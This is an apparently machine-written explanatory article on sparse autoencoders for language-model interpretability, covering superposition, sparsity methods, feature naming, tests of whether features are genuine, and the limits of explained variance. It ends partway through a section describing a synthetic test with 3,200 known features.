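# Are sparse autoencoder features spurious or genuine? Tests, explained variance and transfer to distilled models

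## Sparse autoencoders and the models they are trained on

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained to break down the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model. It rebuilds each internal state of the larger model as a sum of a few components, chosen from many thousands. Researchers call these components features and name many of them after the passages on which they are active, such as "legal text" or "reflection". The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a neural network's behavior through its internal parts. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, and Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, applied it to language models. SAEs quickly grew larger, and in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré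 la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained one with 16 million features on OpenAI's GPT-4. Researchers disagree about whether a feature's name describes the model or only the method and the text.

### Activations and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through a stack of layers. Between layers, the model represents each token as a list of numbers called the activation vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, the vector has 4,096 entries and there are 32 layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its own output to it, so the vector is a running total of everything computed so far. This running total is the residual stream, a description that goes back to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Layers also pass information to each other through the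 stream. *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, traced how some layers write information into small parts of the stream and later layers read it out.

An activation vector is a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Much interpretability research is based on the idea that a property of the text, such as being in French, corresponds to a direction in that space, and that the property is more strongly present the further the vector extends along that direction. A true feature is a property that the model represents in this way, whether or not any method has found it.

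Most true features do not have a neuron (a single unit of a layer) to themselves. In a small one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues found a neuron that fired on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition, in which a network represents more true features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap a little.

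Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to store five properties of unequal importance in two dimensions. When all five were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important, at right angles, and dropped the rest. When each property was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of *nearly* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. Directions that aren't exactly perpendicular interfere, so activity along one registers faintly along its neighbours. Rare properties seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm.

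Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. Counting gives a partial answer. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) notes that once true features outnumber neurons, they cannot each have their own neuron. But neurons can also become polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagined a single on-off neuron and four mutually exclusive contexts, each calling for a different next token. If the neuron fires for one context only, the model's average prediction loss is $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for two, the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favours the neuron that fires for two contexts.

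There is even less reason to expect individual entries in the residual stream to be meaningful. Rotating the whole space and adjusting the weights that read from it and write to it would produce entirely different entries without changing the model's behaviour. Researchers therefore have to search for meaningful directions, and the sparse autoencoder is a tool for doing so.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

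Let $x$ be an activation vector with $n$ entries, and let the autoencoder have $m$ features, where $m$ is much larger than $n$. (He, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Llama Scope*, used 8 and 32 times as many features as dimensions.) The encoder turns $x$ into a list $z$ of $m$ feature activations, nearly all of them zero:

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

Here $W_{\text{enc}}$ is a matrix of learned weights, $b_{\text{enc}}$ a learned offset, and $\sigma$ a function that sets most entries to zero. The decoder adds up the active features:

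$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

The vector $d_i$, the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, is the direction of feature $i$. The whole set of features, with their directions, is the dictionary. Training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

averaged over a very large number of activation vectors, 8 billion of them in the case of Bricken and colleagues. The first term is the reconstruction error, which researchers usually report in rescaled form as explained variance. The second penalises having many features active, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. Nothing in this loss refers to what the language model goes on to do with $x$.

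A case with two dimensions and three features shows the arithmetic. (*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* uses three colours in two dimensions as its own illustration.) Take three directions of length one, at 120 degrees to each other:

$$d_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad d_2 = (-0.5,\ 0.87), \quad d_3 = (-0.5,\ -0.87)$$

and set the offsets to zero. The activation $(2, 0)$ needs one feature, since it equals $2d_1$. The activation $(1.5,\ 0.87)$ needs two, since it equals $2d_1 + d_2$. With $d_1$ alone, the closest one can get is $1.5\,d_1 = (1.5,\ 0)$, which leaves a squared error of about 0.75. If every active feature costs $\lambda$, the second feature earns its place only when $\lambda$ is below 0.75.

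The three directions add up to zero, so $3d_1 + 2d_2 + d_3$ and $4d_1 + 3d_2 + 2d_3$ also rebuild $(1.5,\ 0.87)$ exactly. Reconstruction error is zero for all of these answers, so the researcher chooses between them by preferring few active features, which is an assumption brought to the data.

Interference also occurs here. The dot product of $(1.5,\ 0.87)$ with $d_2$ is zero, although $d_2$ is present with strength one, because the overlap with $d_1$ cancels it. This is one reason to give the encoder its own weights. The encoder row $(0,\ 1.15)$ for the second feature correctly gives 1 for this activation and 0 for $(2, 0)$.

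### Four ways to enforce sparsity

L0 measures sparsity as the average number of features active on a token. In the example, one activation uses one feature and the other uses two, so L0 is 1.5. Most published SAEs control L0 by one of four rules.

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative values to zero and adds the sum of the feature activations, $\lambda\sum_i z_i$, to the loss.
- TopK, which Gao and colleagues adopted, keeps the $k$ largest values on each token and sets the others to zero, so no penalty is necessary.
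- BatchTopK, from Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, keeps the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ tokens, so that some tokens get more than $k$ features and others fewer.
- JumpReLU, from Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, gives each feature a learned threshold, zeroes anything below it, leaves larger values unchanged, and penalises the number of active features directly.

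The later rules were introduced largely to fix a flaw in the first. An L1 penalty depends on the size of an activation as well as its presence, so it shrinks every activation. For the activation $(2, 0)$ and $\lambda = 0.4$, the loss is lowest when $z_1$ is 1.8 instead of the correct value, 2. The autoencoder could also lower the penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving every activation and doubling the length of every direction, so L1 training usually keeps the directions at length one.

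TopK avoids both problems but forces the same number of active features on every token. With BatchTopK, Bussmann and colleagues saw that number range from one to more than 80. BatchTopK's choice of features for one token depends on the rest of the batch, so they switch to a fixed threshold after training, which makes the finished dictionary a JumpReLU one. Both rules remain in use. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) applies TopK to reasoning models, and *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses BatchTopK throughout.

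### How a feature gets its name

Training produces features that have numbers but no names. To name one, a researcher runs a large body of text through the language model, collects the passages on which the feature is most active, and looks for what they have in common. Nobody can do this by hand for a million features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) presents a pipeline that uses other language models to do it.

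*Group-SAE* (2024) describes a typical run. An "explainer" model receives 20 excerpts of 32 tokens, ten that activate the feature and ten picked at random, and writes a short explanation. A "scorer" model then uses the explanation to predict which whole passages activate the feature (*detection*) or which tokens are responsible (*fuzzing*). The score measures how often the scorer is right. For dictionaries trained on a small Llama model, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing. If half of the test passages activate the feature, guessing gives 0.5, so the typical explanation is informative, but the scorer still gets about one judgement in four wrong.

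An explanation that is too broad can also score well. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". An earlier scoring method rated the explanation "stop" highly because it covered every case in which the feature was active, and the method gave little weight to the many other uses of "stop" where the feature was inactive.

These passages and scores concern what activates a feature. To learn how a feature affects the output, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation vector while the model is running, replacing $x$ with $x + \alpha d_i$, and observe how the text changes. Baek and Tegmark (2025), in *Towards Understanding Distilled Reasoning Models*, did this to a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. When they added one feature's direction, the model reasoned at extreme length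 about "What is 5-1?" and checked its answer several times. Paulo and colleagues used the same idea to build a score that measures how well an explanation accounts for the effects of an intervention, and found that it explained some features that the text-based methods missed.

### Base, chat and distilled models

Most large public dictionaries come from base models, which have been pretrained on a large amount of general text and not trained further. The models people use are usually derived from base models. A chat model is a base model that its developer has fine-tuned, or trained further, to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A distilled model has learned from the outputs of a stronger model, called its teacher.

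"Distillation" refers to two different procedures. In the older one, which Baek and Tegmark trace to Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 work, a large network transfers what it has learned to a smaller student, which may start from random weights. In the newer one, a developer fine-tunes an existing model on text generated by a teacher model. The Chinese company DeepSeek used the newer procedure to make DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, starting from the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and training them further on the outputs of its large reasoning model, R1. Four other models in the series started from Qwen, Alibaba's family of open models.

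A model that starts from a base model's weights also has the same residual stream coordinates, at least initially, so direction $d_i$ in the base model has an obvious counterpart in the new model. A student trained from fresh weights ends up with its own coordinates, which are as arbitrary as any rotation, and may not even have the same number of dimensions. Transfer, the researchers' term for using a base model's dictionary unchanged on another model, is therefore sensible to try only when the other model started from the base model's weights.

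Reusing a model's autoencoders on its fine-tuned descendants is attractive partly because it saves computation. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) needed about 12 hours on one NVIDIA A100 processor to train each autoencoder on 500 million tokens of text. That is relatively little text. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope autoencoders took 4 billion tokens at 16,400 features and 16 billion at a million. Each autoencoder also covers only one place in one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B, He and colleagues trained 256 of them, in two sizes at four places in each of 32 layers. Even at 12 hours each, such a set would take about 3,000 processor-hours to train, not counting the work of naming features, and a new set for each fine-tuned descendant would take as long again.

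The other reason to use a single dictionary is that it makes models easier to compare. He and colleagues hoped that public dictionaries would become a "common language" for researchers, and a shared dictionary could do the same for models. Separately trained dictionaries number their features independently, so feature 5,000 in one has nothing to do with feature 5,000 in the other. With a single dictionary, a researcher can run the same passage through Llama-3.1-8B and its distilled successor and see whether feature 5,000 has become more active, provided that its direction still represents the same thing in both.

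## What it means for a feature to be spurious or genuine

Whether feature 5,000 "represents the same thing" in two models depends on what a researcher claims it represents. A feature that is active whenever the word "wait" appears is genuine as a detector of that word. A researcher who has seen it fire when a model stops to correct itself might name it "reflection". The feature is spurious as a detector of reflection, even though its direction and activations haven't changed. It also fires on "wait for the bus" and doesn't fire when the model corrects itself in other words.

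Whether a feature is spurious therefore depends on the claim made about it. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about sentiment. A feature may predict the sentiment of a text, let a researcher steer the sentiment of the output, or represent the sentiment the model assigns to the text, and each of these needs its own test.

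Calling a feature "real" or "spurious" can mislead when the claim being tested isn't stated. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) tested which of the 512 most active features at one layer of a small model, Pythia-70M, were associated with positive or negative labels on film reviews. The test selected 129, and the paper describes the other 75% as noise or spurious correlations. But a feature that reliably detects dates would fail this test, since dates have little to do with whether a reviewer liked a film. A feature could also pass without playing any part in how the model judges sentiment. Passing shows only that a feature is associated with the label, which is much weaker than showing that it is one of the "real computational patterns" the paper sets out to find.

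### Five claims and what would refute them

Researchers make at least five claims about features that are easy to confuse.

| Claim about the feature | What would refute it | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| It reflects what the model learned, and not just the text | An equally good feature turns up in the same network with random weights | Comparison with a randomised network |
| A fresh training run would find it again | Dictionaries trained from other random seeds contain no close match | Retraining and matching of directions |
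| It tracks the behaviour it is named for | It fires without the behaviour, or stays silent when the behaviour occurs | Counterexamples and paraphrases |
| The model uses it | Changing it leaves the output as it was, and no backup route explains why | Intervention with controls |
| It belongs to one model and not to its relative | The other model represents the same property | Search for the property in both models |

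A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it is a natural baseline for testing whether a feature reflects learning. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found that explanations of features from random networks often scored about as well as explanations from trained ones. This may be because language is itself sparse, since any given word is rare, and a random network largely preserves that structure. Heap and colleagues grant that a dictionary might accurately describe the simple computation that a random network performs. So a feature that detects the word "wait" can fail to be evidence of learning even if the trained model relies on it, because any language model has to register which word it is reading.

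Training an autoencoder also involves chance, because its weights start from random values. To test whether a feature recurs, researchers retrain with new seeds and look for a similar direction, for example one with a cosine similarity above 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular). *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) reports a match for 93.3% of features in a dictionary of only 15, compared with the roughly 30% it cites from Paulo and Belrose for large dictionaries. A feature that doesn't recur isn't necessarily noise. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that unstable features concentrate in regions of the activation space that do recur, as if each run had drawn different axes on the same plane. Lamsiyah and colleagues note that recurrence doesn't confirm a feature's name either. For example, a feature that detects the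 word "wait" could recur in every run and still be mislabeled "reflection".

How to test what a feature tracks depends on the name given to the feature. Replacing "wait" with "hold on" should stop a detector of the word "wait" from activating, but it should not stop a detector of reflection. Lamsiyah and colleagues give the general rule that a control must preserve whatever the claim treats as unchanging. They consider selected activating passages alone to be weak evidence for a name. Stronger evidence comes from near misses, which are texts that resemble examples of the named property but lack it.

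To show that the model uses a feature, a researcher has to intervene, either by steering or by ablation, which sets the feature's activation to zero. The edit should change nothing else. If the researcher replaces the activation vector with an edited reconstruction, the reconstruction error disappears along with the feature, and the output may change for that reason alone. Adding only the difference avoids the problem:

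$$x' = x + (z_i' - z_i)\, d_i$$

Here $z_i$ is the feature's original activation and $z_i'$ the new one.

The claim that a feature belongs to one model and not to a related model is hard to support because it requires evidence that the second model lacks the feature. A dictionary may lack a feature because the model doesn't represent the property or because the dictionary's training failed to find it. Crosscoders, which learn shared features for two models at once, can also make a feature seem missing from one model when both models represent the property.

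### Three criteria for a reasoning feature

Researchers often look for reasoning features by contrastive selection, picking those that activate much more strongly on reasoning text than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, treat the results as candidates only. They call a feature a genuine reasoning feature if and only if it meets three criteria:

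- Reasoning specificity: the feature activates reliably on text that involves reasoning, and substantially less on other text.
- Non-spurious correlation: it does not activate on non-reasoning text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
- Semantic invariance: its activation stays about the same when someone changes the vocabulary, tone or presentation but leaves the logical content alone.

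A feature that detects the word "wait" can do well on reasoning specificity, because the word is common in written-out reasoning and rarer elsewhere, but it fails the other two criteria. Ma and colleagues found no feature that met all three in the settings they tested.

Ma and colleagues describe the definition as "intentionally strict", and it may be too strict. A language model predicts each token from all the text so far, including its own output, so writing "wait" may make a correction more likely. A feature that promotes the word would then be part of how the model backtracks, even though it also fires on unrelated text, such as a sentence about a bus. Ma and colleagues accept that wording can be a genuine part of how a model expresses reasoning. But they argue that steering such a feature may produce more backtracking only because the model already tends to backtrack after "wait", which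 doesn't make the feature a representation of reflection.

Both sides can be right, because the objection is about what the model uses and the criteria are about what a feature tracks. If the claim is that a feature indicates when the model is reflecting, the criteria are fair, and false alarms on bus timetables count against it. If the claim is that the feature helps the model to reflect, the criteria could exclude a feature that does help. They could also admit one that has no effect on any answer, since none of the three involves the model's output.

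Testing for semantic invariance requires someone to judge whether two texts contain the same reasoning, and the test is only as reliable as that judgement. For example, "7 × 8 is 54. Wait, no, 56" and "7 × 8 is 56" reach the same result, but the second leaves out the mistake and the correction, so it isn't a fair paraphrase for testing a feature named "reflection".

"Reasoning" is also a very broad name. A feature that tracked counterfactual reasoning perfectly would not activate on most proofs and most arithmetic, so it would look unreliable in a test on reasoning text in general. Narrowing both the name and the test solves this problem. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, similarly argue that one can ask whether a feature stands for a single concept only after specifying a set of concepts and a level of detail.

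### Stable features with no causal effect

A feature can appear in every training run and track its property well even if ablating it leaves the output unchanged. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) distinguishes two empirical claims, that a plausible decomposition has been recovered and that the model uses it, and only an intervention can tell them apart.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) give an example from Google's Gemma-2-9B in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", the model assigns "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. They ranked features by a statistical measure of their importance for predicting the answer. Ablating the top-ranked feature barely changed the probability. Ablating the 23rd-ranked feature raised it to 0.403, although that edit was only a quarter of the size. They chose this example after the fact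 for its contrast, so it doesn't show how common such cases are.

Their general argument doesn't depend on it. In a simplified version, every activation vector that ordinary text produces has the form $(t, 0)$, and the output is always $t$. Two different networks would fit these observations equally well:

$$F(x_1, x_2) = x_1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad G(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 5x_2$$

If the activation moves one unit along the second axis, the output of $F$ doesn't change, but the output of $G$ rises by 5. No correlation or ranking computed from ordinary text can distinguish the two networks, because activations on ordinary text never move along that axis. Researchers can distinguish them by computing the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the activation moves in each direction. Among ablations that had some effect, Guo and colleagues found that the gradient correctly predicted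 whether the output would go up or down in 91–97% of cases, while a linear fit to the observed activations was right in 17–35%.

Interventions can mislead as well. Ablating a feature that the model normally uses may change nothing, because the model may carry the same information along another route. An intervention can also change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use, as in a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues that Lamsiyah and colleagues describe. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation tracks a concept but has no connection to the output, while the second affects the output but is normally zero. The direction $(0.71,\ 0.71)$ mixes the two. If we replace the component of the activation $(1, 0)$ along that direction with the component from a contrasting activation, $(-1, 0)$, the result is $(0, -1)$. The output changes because the second coordinate is no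 longer zero.

A stable feature with no causal effect is genuine as a description of what the activations contain, and someone who only wants to monitor the model could rely on it. But it is spurious as an explanation of the output, at least for the prompts and interventions tested.

### Directions that mix two concepts

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) illustrates mixing with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features uses two of them, "blue" and "square", to reconstruct a blue square. A dictionary with nine features can have one for each combination, so it needs only one to reconstruct the same input. Both dictionaries reconstruct equally well, so training for sparsity favours the one with nine features, even though the network represents six properties.

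The "blue square" feature is a genuine detector of blue squares, but calling it a true feature would mean that the network has a separate direction for them, and it is spurious as evidence of that. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature can still be useful for controlling a model when the account of its role in the model's computation is wrong.

To look for such mixtures in a real model, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a first one. The first had 49,152 features and came from GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model. The second had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into components for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given descriptions of a feature's components, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct feature out of five 73%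 of the time, compared with 20% by chance. However, the components accounted for only 55% of the variance in the directions, and the second autoencoder was trained to find sparse combinations. The experiment therefore shows that the Einstein direction can be described as a sum of simpler ones, but not that GPT-2 builds it that way.

Some mixtures have no common theme. Zhang and Wang imagine a feature that fires on mentions of Socrates and also on mentions of Los Angeles. The label "Socrates" would leave out half of its meaning. "Socrates or Los Angeles" would be accurate, but a long enough list of triggers fits any feature, so we learn little from its accuracy. Mixed features also matter more when they are highly active. Across hundreds of dictionaries, Zhang and Wang found that the features accounting for the largest share of activation were systematically less interpretable than the rest,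 a pattern hidden by averages that count every feature equally.

### Splitting and absorption

A feature's meaning can also depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found that a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII text. The broad feature was still a genuine detector of base64, so the split is evidence only against the stronger claim that the feature was one of the model's basic units.

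Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). The Einstein example suggests that features in large dictionaries are often not atomic. To test completeness, Leask and colleagues took features from a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 and inserted them one at a time into a dictionary of 768. Features that closely resembled an existing one tended to make the reconstruction worse, because the dictionary then represented the same information twice. Features with a cosine similarity below 0.7 to every feature in the smaller dictionary tended to improve the reconstruction, so they carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. One of these, a feature for the phrase "make sure", had no counterpart among the 768. They conclude that no single size gives a canonical set and advise researchers to choose the size that suits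 their task. They leave open whether canonical units exist at all.

Splitting can be harmless. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found that a Gemma-2-2B dictionary had one feature for tokens beginning with a lower-case "l" and another for those beginning with a capital "L". Anyone interested in the letter can use both features.

They also found a worse kind of splitting, which they call absorption, in which a specific feature absorbs a general one. Feature 6510 in another Gemma-2-2B dictionary seemed to detect tokens starting with "S", and as a classifier it reached an F1 score of 0.81 (the score combines false alarms and misses, and 1 is perfect). But it did not activate on "short", a word the model can spell, and a feature for that word, number 1085, activated instead. The direction of feature 1085 contained a small "starts with S" component, and the feature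 fired about five times as strongly as feature 6510 usually did, so it contributed a similar amount of that component. Ablating feature 1085 had a large effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but the effect vanished when Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component beforehand.

The sparsity penalty explains why a "starts with S" feature can stay off on a word that starts with S. Let $p$ and $c$ be perpendicular unit vectors, with $p$ the direction for "starts with S" and $c$ the direction for "short". The token "short" has both properties, so its activation is $p + c$. Two separate features can reconstruct this exactly, each with an activation of 1, for a total L1 penalty of 2. One feature with the direction $(p + c)/\sqrt{2}$ can also reconstruct it exactly, with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$ and so a penalty of about 1.41. The loss is therefore lower if this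 combined feature fires on "short" and the "starts with S" feature stays off.

Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data built from four known properties. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only in the presence of another. They then found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested, with more in wider and sparser ones. They measured it only for the first letters of words, a task they chose because the right answer is always known. They probably undercount absorption on that task, because they count a case only if the main features are completely inactive and one other feature clearly dominates.

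When feature 6510 is active, the token very probably starts with "S", but its inactivity is only weak evidence that the token doesn't, since the model may hold the same information in a different feature. This complicates any test of semantic invariance. If a supposed reasoning feature stops activating when the text is paraphrased, it may have tracked the wording all along, or a more specific feature may activate on the new wording instead. The claim that this one feature tracks reasoning is wrong in either case, but in the second, the model may still represent reasoning along a direction that several features share.

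## What explained variance measures and what it misses

Explained variance, one of the scores researchers report most often for a dictionary, measures only how accurately the dictionary reconstructs a model's activations. A dictionary with absorbed features can therefore score as high as one without them. Yet according to Korznikov and colleagues, earlier work has treated good reconstruction as evidence that an autoencoder has learned the model's true features.

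### The formula and its readings

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

As before, $x$ is an activation vector and $\hat{x}$ its reconstruction. $\bar{x}$ is the average activation vector, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the tokens of the evaluation text. The numerator is the reconstruction error. The denominator is the total variance of the activations, which equals the error from guessing $\bar{x}$ for every token. Some papers report the fraction itself, called the "fraction of variance unexplained", so an explained variance of 0.85 corresponds to an unexplained fraction of 0.15.

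A score of 1 means the autoencoder rebuilds every vector exactly, and 0 means it does no better than always outputting the average vector. The score has no lower limit, although Korznikov and colleagues describe it as running from 0 to 1. One partly random autoencoder in their tables averages −0.017. A negative score means that always outputting the average would have been more accurate. For example, if the average is zero and an autoencoder returns every vector with its sign reversed, the error is four times the variance and the score is −3.

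The score gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Take any set of perpendicular axes, and let $v_i$ be the variance along axis $i$, $e_i$ the average squared error along it, and $V$ the total variance. Then

$$\text{explained variance} = \sum_i \frac{v_i}{V}\left(1 - \frac{e_i}{v_i}\right)$$

The term in brackets is the explained variance along one axis. The overall score is the average of these terms, weighted by each axis's share of the total variance.

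Suppose one direction carries 90% of the variance, a perpendicular direction representing a behaviour such as backtracking carries 2%, and the remaining 8% lies in other directions. A dictionary that rebuilds only the large direction scores 0.90 but misses backtracking entirely. Rebuilding the behaviour perfectly as well would raise its score only to 0.92. A second dictionary that rebuilds everything except the large direction scores 0.10, although it captures the behaviour completely. Explained variance computed along the behaviour's direction alone would be 0 for the first dictionary and 1 for the second, but researchers can compute it only if they already know that direction, and they often train a dictionary because they don't.

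A property can account for little of the variance because it is weak or because it is rare. If it is present on a fraction $p$ of tokens, always with strength $a$, it contributes $p(1-p)a^2$ to the variance. A property present on 10% of tokens contributes $0.09a^2$, about 90 times as much as an equally strong property present on 0.1% of them. An autoencoder with a limited number of features therefore lowers its error most by learning the common properties first.

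### Loss recovered

Explained variance takes no account of what the language model does with its activations. Loss recovered does, because it measures how well the model predicts text when it has to run on the reconstructions. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *SAEBench*, a suite of evaluations for sparse autoencoders, define it as

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

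$H_{\text{orig}}$ is the model's average next-token loss with its original activations, $H^*$ is its loss when the reconstructions replace them, and $H_0$ is its loss when zeros replace them. A score of 1 means the model predicts as well with the reconstructions as with the original activations, and 0 means it predicts as badly as it does with zeros.

Using zeros as the baseline makes loss recovered look high. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 3.2 with the reconstructions and 10.0 with zeros. Loss recovered is then $6.8/7.0$, or about 0.97. If zeros had raised the loss only to 5.0, the same reconstructions would have scored 0.90, even though they still raise the loss by 0.2. That increase is therefore worth reporting alongside the ratio.

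Explained variance and loss recovered can disagree. Failing to rebuild a high-variance direction that later layers hardly use lowers explained variance but barely changes the loss, while missing a low-variance direction that later layers depend on raises the loss but barely changes explained variance. The two scores also have different zero points. An autoencoder that returned the average vector for every token would have an explained variance of exactly 0, but its loss recovered would be above 0 whenever substituting the average vector raises the loss less than substituting zeros.

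Loss recovered is also an average over tokens, so it can miss rare behaviours. If a behaviour matters on one token in 1,000, and losing it raises the loss on those tokens by 2, the average loss rises by 0.002. In the example with losses of 3.0 and 10.0, loss recovered falls by about 0.0003.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that loss recovered can level off long before the features stabilize. They compared autoencoders trained on between 5 million and 50 million tokens with others trained on 500 million. Loss recovered was only modestly lower with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and with 25 million it was generally very close. But for one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of the features learned from 5 million tokens, and 29% of those learned from 50 million, had a close one-to-one match among the features learned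 from 500 million. Some mismatch would remain with any amount of data, since two full-length runs with different seeds don't match perfectly either.

### Sparsity, outliers and evaluation text

Explained variance also depends on choices that have little to do with whether the features are genuine, such as L0, the average number of features active per token. A dictionary that is allowed 100 features per token can fit the activation more closely than one that is allowed 20, so researchers usually plot reconstruction against L0 and prefer the method that reconstructs best at a given L0.

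Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, showed that this comparison can favour the wrong dictionary. They built artificial activations from 50 known properties, of which 11 were present on average, and made some properties tend to occur together. An autoencoder with an L0 of 11 learned all 50 correctly. At an L0 of 5, a trained autoencoder had a mean squared error of 2.73, while a dictionary of the true directions had an error of 4.88. The trained autoencoder had too few active features to represent every property present, so it reduced its error by mixing them. It added a little of each property to the directions of others that often occur with it, and subtracted a little from the directions of those that rarely do. For example, a feature for French poetry might contain a small negative amount of "Harry Potter".

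Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is below the true value, the correct dictionary isn't even a local minimum of the error, so training will move away from it. Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate it by finding the L0 where the feature directions overlap least, a method that gave the right answer on their artificial data. They conclude that most commonly used dictionaries have too low an L0. If so, ranking those dictionaries by reconstruction at a fixed L0 partly rewards them for mixing features.

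Outliers matter because the errors are squared. A few tokens, often the first in a passage, can have activation vectors many times longer than the rest. Take 999 ordinary tokens, each at a squared distance of 1 from the average, and one outlier at a squared distance of 10,000. A dictionary that rebuilds the outlier perfectly and returns the average for all the others scores

$$1 - \frac{999}{10{,}999} \approx 0.91$$

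Without the outlier it scores 0. A dictionary that explains 80% of the variance on the ordinary tokens but returns the average for the outlier scores 0.07 with the outlier included and 0.8 without it. Two papers that treat such tokens differently may therefore report very different scores for the same dictionary.

The evaluation text affects both the error and the variance used to calculate the score. An autoencoder trained on web pages may make larger errors on mathematical proofs. But the score can fall even if the errors stay the same size, because activations on a narrow kind of text vary less. With an average squared error of 0.2 and a variance of 1 on mixed text, explained variance is 0.80. If the variance on proofs alone is 0.5 and the error is still 0.2, explained variance falls to 0.60, although the autoencoder reconstructs activations just as accurately on average.

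The choice of training activations also affects reconstruction and interpretability, and it can improve one without improving the other. Ghosh and colleagues trained some autoencoders on random samples of activations and others on activations selected to lie far apart, a method that favours long vectors. For the same amount of data, the random samples gave better loss recovered. The selected activations, however, gave features that were easier to explain automatically in 79% of comparisons.

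### A test with 3,200 known features

In a language model there is no list of true features to check a dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated artificial activations from a list of their own. They drew 3,200 random directions of length one in a space of 100 dimensions, and made each activation by adding up a random selection of them:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{3200} b_i\, c_i\, f_i$$

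Here $f_i$ is a true direction, $b_i$ is 1 if that direction is present and 0 if it isn't, and $c_i$ is its strength, which was usually close to 1. On average, 20 directions were present. Earlier tests of this kind typically used about two features per dimension. Korznikov and colleagues used 32, which is closer to the ratio in the dictionaries that researchers train on language models.

The settings were chosen to favor the autoencoders, with exactly 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20. The tests covered TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders. Matryoshka autoencoders train nested groups of features and require each group to rebuild the activation by itself. The recovery score for each true direction was its cosine similarity to the closest direction in the dictionary.

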